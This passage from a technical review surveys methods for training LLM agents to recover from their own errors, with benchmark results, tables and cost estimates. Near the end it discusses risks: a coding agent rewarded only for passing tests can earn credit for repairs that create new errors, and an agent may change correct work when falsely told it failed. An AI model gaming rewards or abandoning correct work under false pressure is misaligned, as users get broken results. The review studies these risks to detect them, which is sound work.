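Branching solved about six more of the 89 tasks than standard GRPO. If the scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, or six tasks, so the experiment can't establish that branching alone helps. The gain from the whole pipeline is more certain, because the pipeline also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 45.2% to 58.4% and its Terminal-Bench scores by 6.7 to 12.4 points in three harnesses not used in training.

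Some of the improvement probably has little to do with recovery. The model's score on the 2025 AIME math competition rose from 73.3% to 93.3%, or six more problems out of 30, and solving those problems doesn't involve repairing an environment.

Xie and colleagues also used a judge model, with people checking its labels, to estimate how often agents repaired five types of error. Branching gave the highest recovery rate for every type, but that rate was at most 32% for errors of planning, implementation, verification and resource management. It was higher for the fifth type, misuse of terminal commands. Each model made its own errors, so the rates don't compare recoveries from the same mistakes.

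In each of five case studies, two versions of the agent started from the same failure. In one, the agent couldn't start a virtual machine because an earlier launch was still using port 2222. The version trained with standard GRPO kept changing the processor and network options and got the same error. The version trained with branching found the process using the port, stopped it and restarted the virtual machine. In another case, the agent had repeatedly deleted and rebuilt a half-finished Git server. The standard GRPO version kept deleting, while the branching version first checked which parts already worked.

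### Searching for mistakes and recoveries

An earlier method, *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), joins parts of recorded runs instead of generating a new continuation. It uses tree search, in which many runs branch off from shared beginnings. The agent reads a failed run and finds the first error it can recognize. The method then cuts the run there and attaches a successful branch that started from the same earlier state. According to *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the agent labels each action in the failed run as good, bad or uncertain, and the method uses the search only to collect data.

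Yuan and colleagues repeat the process as the agent improves. On three interactive environments, their agents scored 5.59% above the comparison methods. Splicing takes little extra work, but the mistake never happened in the successful branch. If the failed branch only opened `linter.py`, the agent can open `config.py` next, but if the failed branch edited `linter.py`, the successful branch contains no step that undoes the edit.

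Bu and colleagues restore the failed state and actually run the recovery. They start with four attempts per task, then extend the tree from both successful and failed runs. In successful runs, they branch off at fragile states, where the agent is likely to go wrong. In failed runs, a model uses neighboring branches to identify the error, then writes advice for an agent that attempts the recovery.

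To find fragile states, they sample several next actions and have a critic model judge them. If the critic approves a share $r_i$ of the actions in state $i$, its score is

$$f_i = (1-r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{\text{parent}}+1)}{V_i+1}}$$

where $V_i$ is the number of times the search has already branched from that state, $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count for the state before it, and $c$ is 0.25. The search branches from the state with the highest score. The first term favors states where the agent often errs, and the second favors states the search has neglected. If the critic approves half the actions and $V_{\text{parent}}$ is 3, the score is 0.79 before the search has branched there and 0.65 after it has done so three times.

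Students trained for 100,000 steps on independent attempts completed 12.1% of tasks after an error. With a similar budget for runs and the same number of training steps, adding branches from fragile states raised this to 14.4%, adding recoveries instead raised it to 18.1%, and adding both raised it to 22.1%.

Advice made surprisingly little difference to the agent that generated the recoveries, which completed 42.9% of a set of erroneous cases without help and 46.1% with the full procedure. ReRail probably depends more on its hints, since its base model almost never recovered without them. A developer with a more capable agent could first let it try to recover without hints, so that there are none to remove afterwards.

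*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a simpler procedure called CAFT. An expert model judges every turn of a student's run. If an action is wrong, it stays in the context, and the student learns to write a critique followed by the corrected action. Each correction comes immediately after its mistake, so the training data doesn't show how to trace an error back over many turns.

### Whose mistakes, and how many

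Bu and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether the source of the errors matters. They trained a 7B model on 100,000 steps in each case and varied the 10% of those steps that contained reflection on an error.

| Main data | Reflections on errors | Errors noticed | Tasks completed after an error | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human | Human errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
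| Human | Agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' | Agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Replacing 10,000 reflections on human errors with 10,000 on agents' errors raised task completion after an error by 8 points. The corrections in the two sets also came from different sources, so the type of error may not explain the whole gain. The agents' errors came from three agents other than the student, so mistakes by other models may be realistic enough to be useful.

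A small share of reflection raised OSWorld success, but a larger share lowered it. Success was 18.5% without reflection, 21.4% when reflection made up 10% of the steps, and 14.8% when it made up 30%. These results can be consistent with ReRail, where every training run is a recovery, because Bu and colleagues count individual steps. If three steps of a 40-step recovery deal with the error and the rest complete the task, only 7.5% of the steps are reflection. A developer should probably monitor the share of reflection steps rather than the share of runs that contain a recovery.

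Short recoveries gave most of the benefit. When Bu and colleagues kept only reflection data in which the agent finished the task within five steps of the error, student models completed 20.7% of tasks after an error, compared with 22.1% with no limit and 12.1% with no reflection data. However, the test started at most five steps after a mistake, so longer recoveries may matter more for errors that stay hidden.

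### Practicing repairs on a simulated robot

Reinforcement learning can also start from errors that a developer planned. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to choose actions for a robot arm. A language model wrote tasks that each included a mistake, such as putting an object in the wrong place. The researchers executed each mistake in a simulator and saved the result, so the errors were scripted rather than the trained model's own failures.

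They tested the model on ERR-Bench, which contains 1,503 saved states from tasks outside the training set, a third of them from just after an error. Recovery rate is the share of errors the model corrected. Strict recovery also requires it to finish the task without further mistakes.

| Training | Recovery rate | Strict recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.95% | 0.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 42.52% | 8.58% |
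| Reinforcement learning without recovery data | 39.12% | 11.57% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery data | 65.47% | 22.16% |

Practice improved the model's ability to correct errors only when it started from error states. The gain was largest on the easiest repair, moving the arm when it blocked the camera's view, where success rose from 40.72% after fine-tuning to 89.22%. When an object was in the wrong place, success rose from 26.95% to 40.12%.

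The reward after each action also mattered. When Wang and colleagues stopped penalizing actions that created new errors, strict recovery fell from 22.16% to 7.78%. A coding agent rewarded only when the tests pass can also earn full credit for a repair that creates new errors. Checking each action is harder in a repository, where a temporary failure may be a necessary part of the fix.

### What the data costs

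A snapshot preserves running processes and doesn't depend on repeating the run exactly, but at 2 gigabytes each, 10,000 snapshots would take up 20 terabytes of storage. Replay needs only the starting snapshot and the recorded actions, and makes no model calls. But an automatic update or a changed website can lead to a different state, so each replay needs checking. Neither method can reverse an effect outside the machine, such as an email sent to a real customer.

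Finding root causes also takes a lot of work. Hu and colleagues simplified it by building tasks with known correct values, but this worked for only 135 of the 184 original tasks. Most coding tasks come with tests for the final result but no record of correct intermediate steps, so starting from the end of a failed run is usually more practical.

Generating the recoveries can take far more compute than training on them. Fine-tuning the ReRail model took 1,152 GPU-hours. Hu and colleagues put the cost of the 3,350 teacher attempts at about $4,720, or $1.41 each, but their cost tables leave out the student's attempts. Under the rule they describe, each call to the teacher follows 24 failed attempts by the student, which makes 80,400 failures in total. At the rate they report for other takeovers by the same model, those failures alone would have taken about 108,000 GPU-hours.

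That rate assumes one run at a time on eight GPUs, and running many at once would reduce it considerably. Even so, a developer should check how often later attempts succeed before allowing 24 of them. Calling the teacher after the first few failures may be much cheaper, but fewer recoveries would be in the student's own style.

Bu and colleagues spent about $48,100 over 16 days to generate data for 20,000 tasks, or $2.40 per task. API calls cost $21,700, GPU servers $19,900, and the desktop environments $6,500.

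### Learning to doubt correct work

A student that trains only on faulty histories may learn to treat every history as faulty. Bu and colleagues give an example in which their agent, shopping for discounted shirts, was on a page that hadn't finished loading. The agent treated it as the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from there.

Some of ReRail's gain in awareness could come from a general distrust of earlier work. Every state in its takeover test contains an error, and the judge gives credit for suspecting a problem in the earlier work even if the agent doesn't identify the right one, so an agent that always distrusted its history would score well. The higher clean-start scores suggest that the trained model doesn't question correct histories often enough to cancel the benefits, but Hu and colleagues don't report how often it does so.

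False alarms can outnumber justified ones even if an agent is unlikely to question any given correct history. Suppose one history in ten contains an error, and the agent questions 35% of the faulty histories and 10% of the correct ones. In 1,000 histories, it would raise 35 justified alarms and 90 false ones.

Some training examples should therefore continue the task from a correct history. CAFT includes such examples by training the student to repeat its own actions on turns the expert judged correct. In ReTerm's reinforcement learning, most groups start from the beginning of a task with no mention of failure.

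Another risk is that the agent will learn to change correct work when it is told that its attempt failed, because ReTerm's warning is always true in training. Users sometimes report a failure when the agent's work is correct and the problem is elsewhere. To test for this risk, a developer can restore runs that passed to the point where they ended, tell the agent that it failed, and run the verifier again after it responds. If many of those runs now fail, the agent needs training examples in which it investigates the complaint, finds that its work is correct, and leaves the work unchanged.
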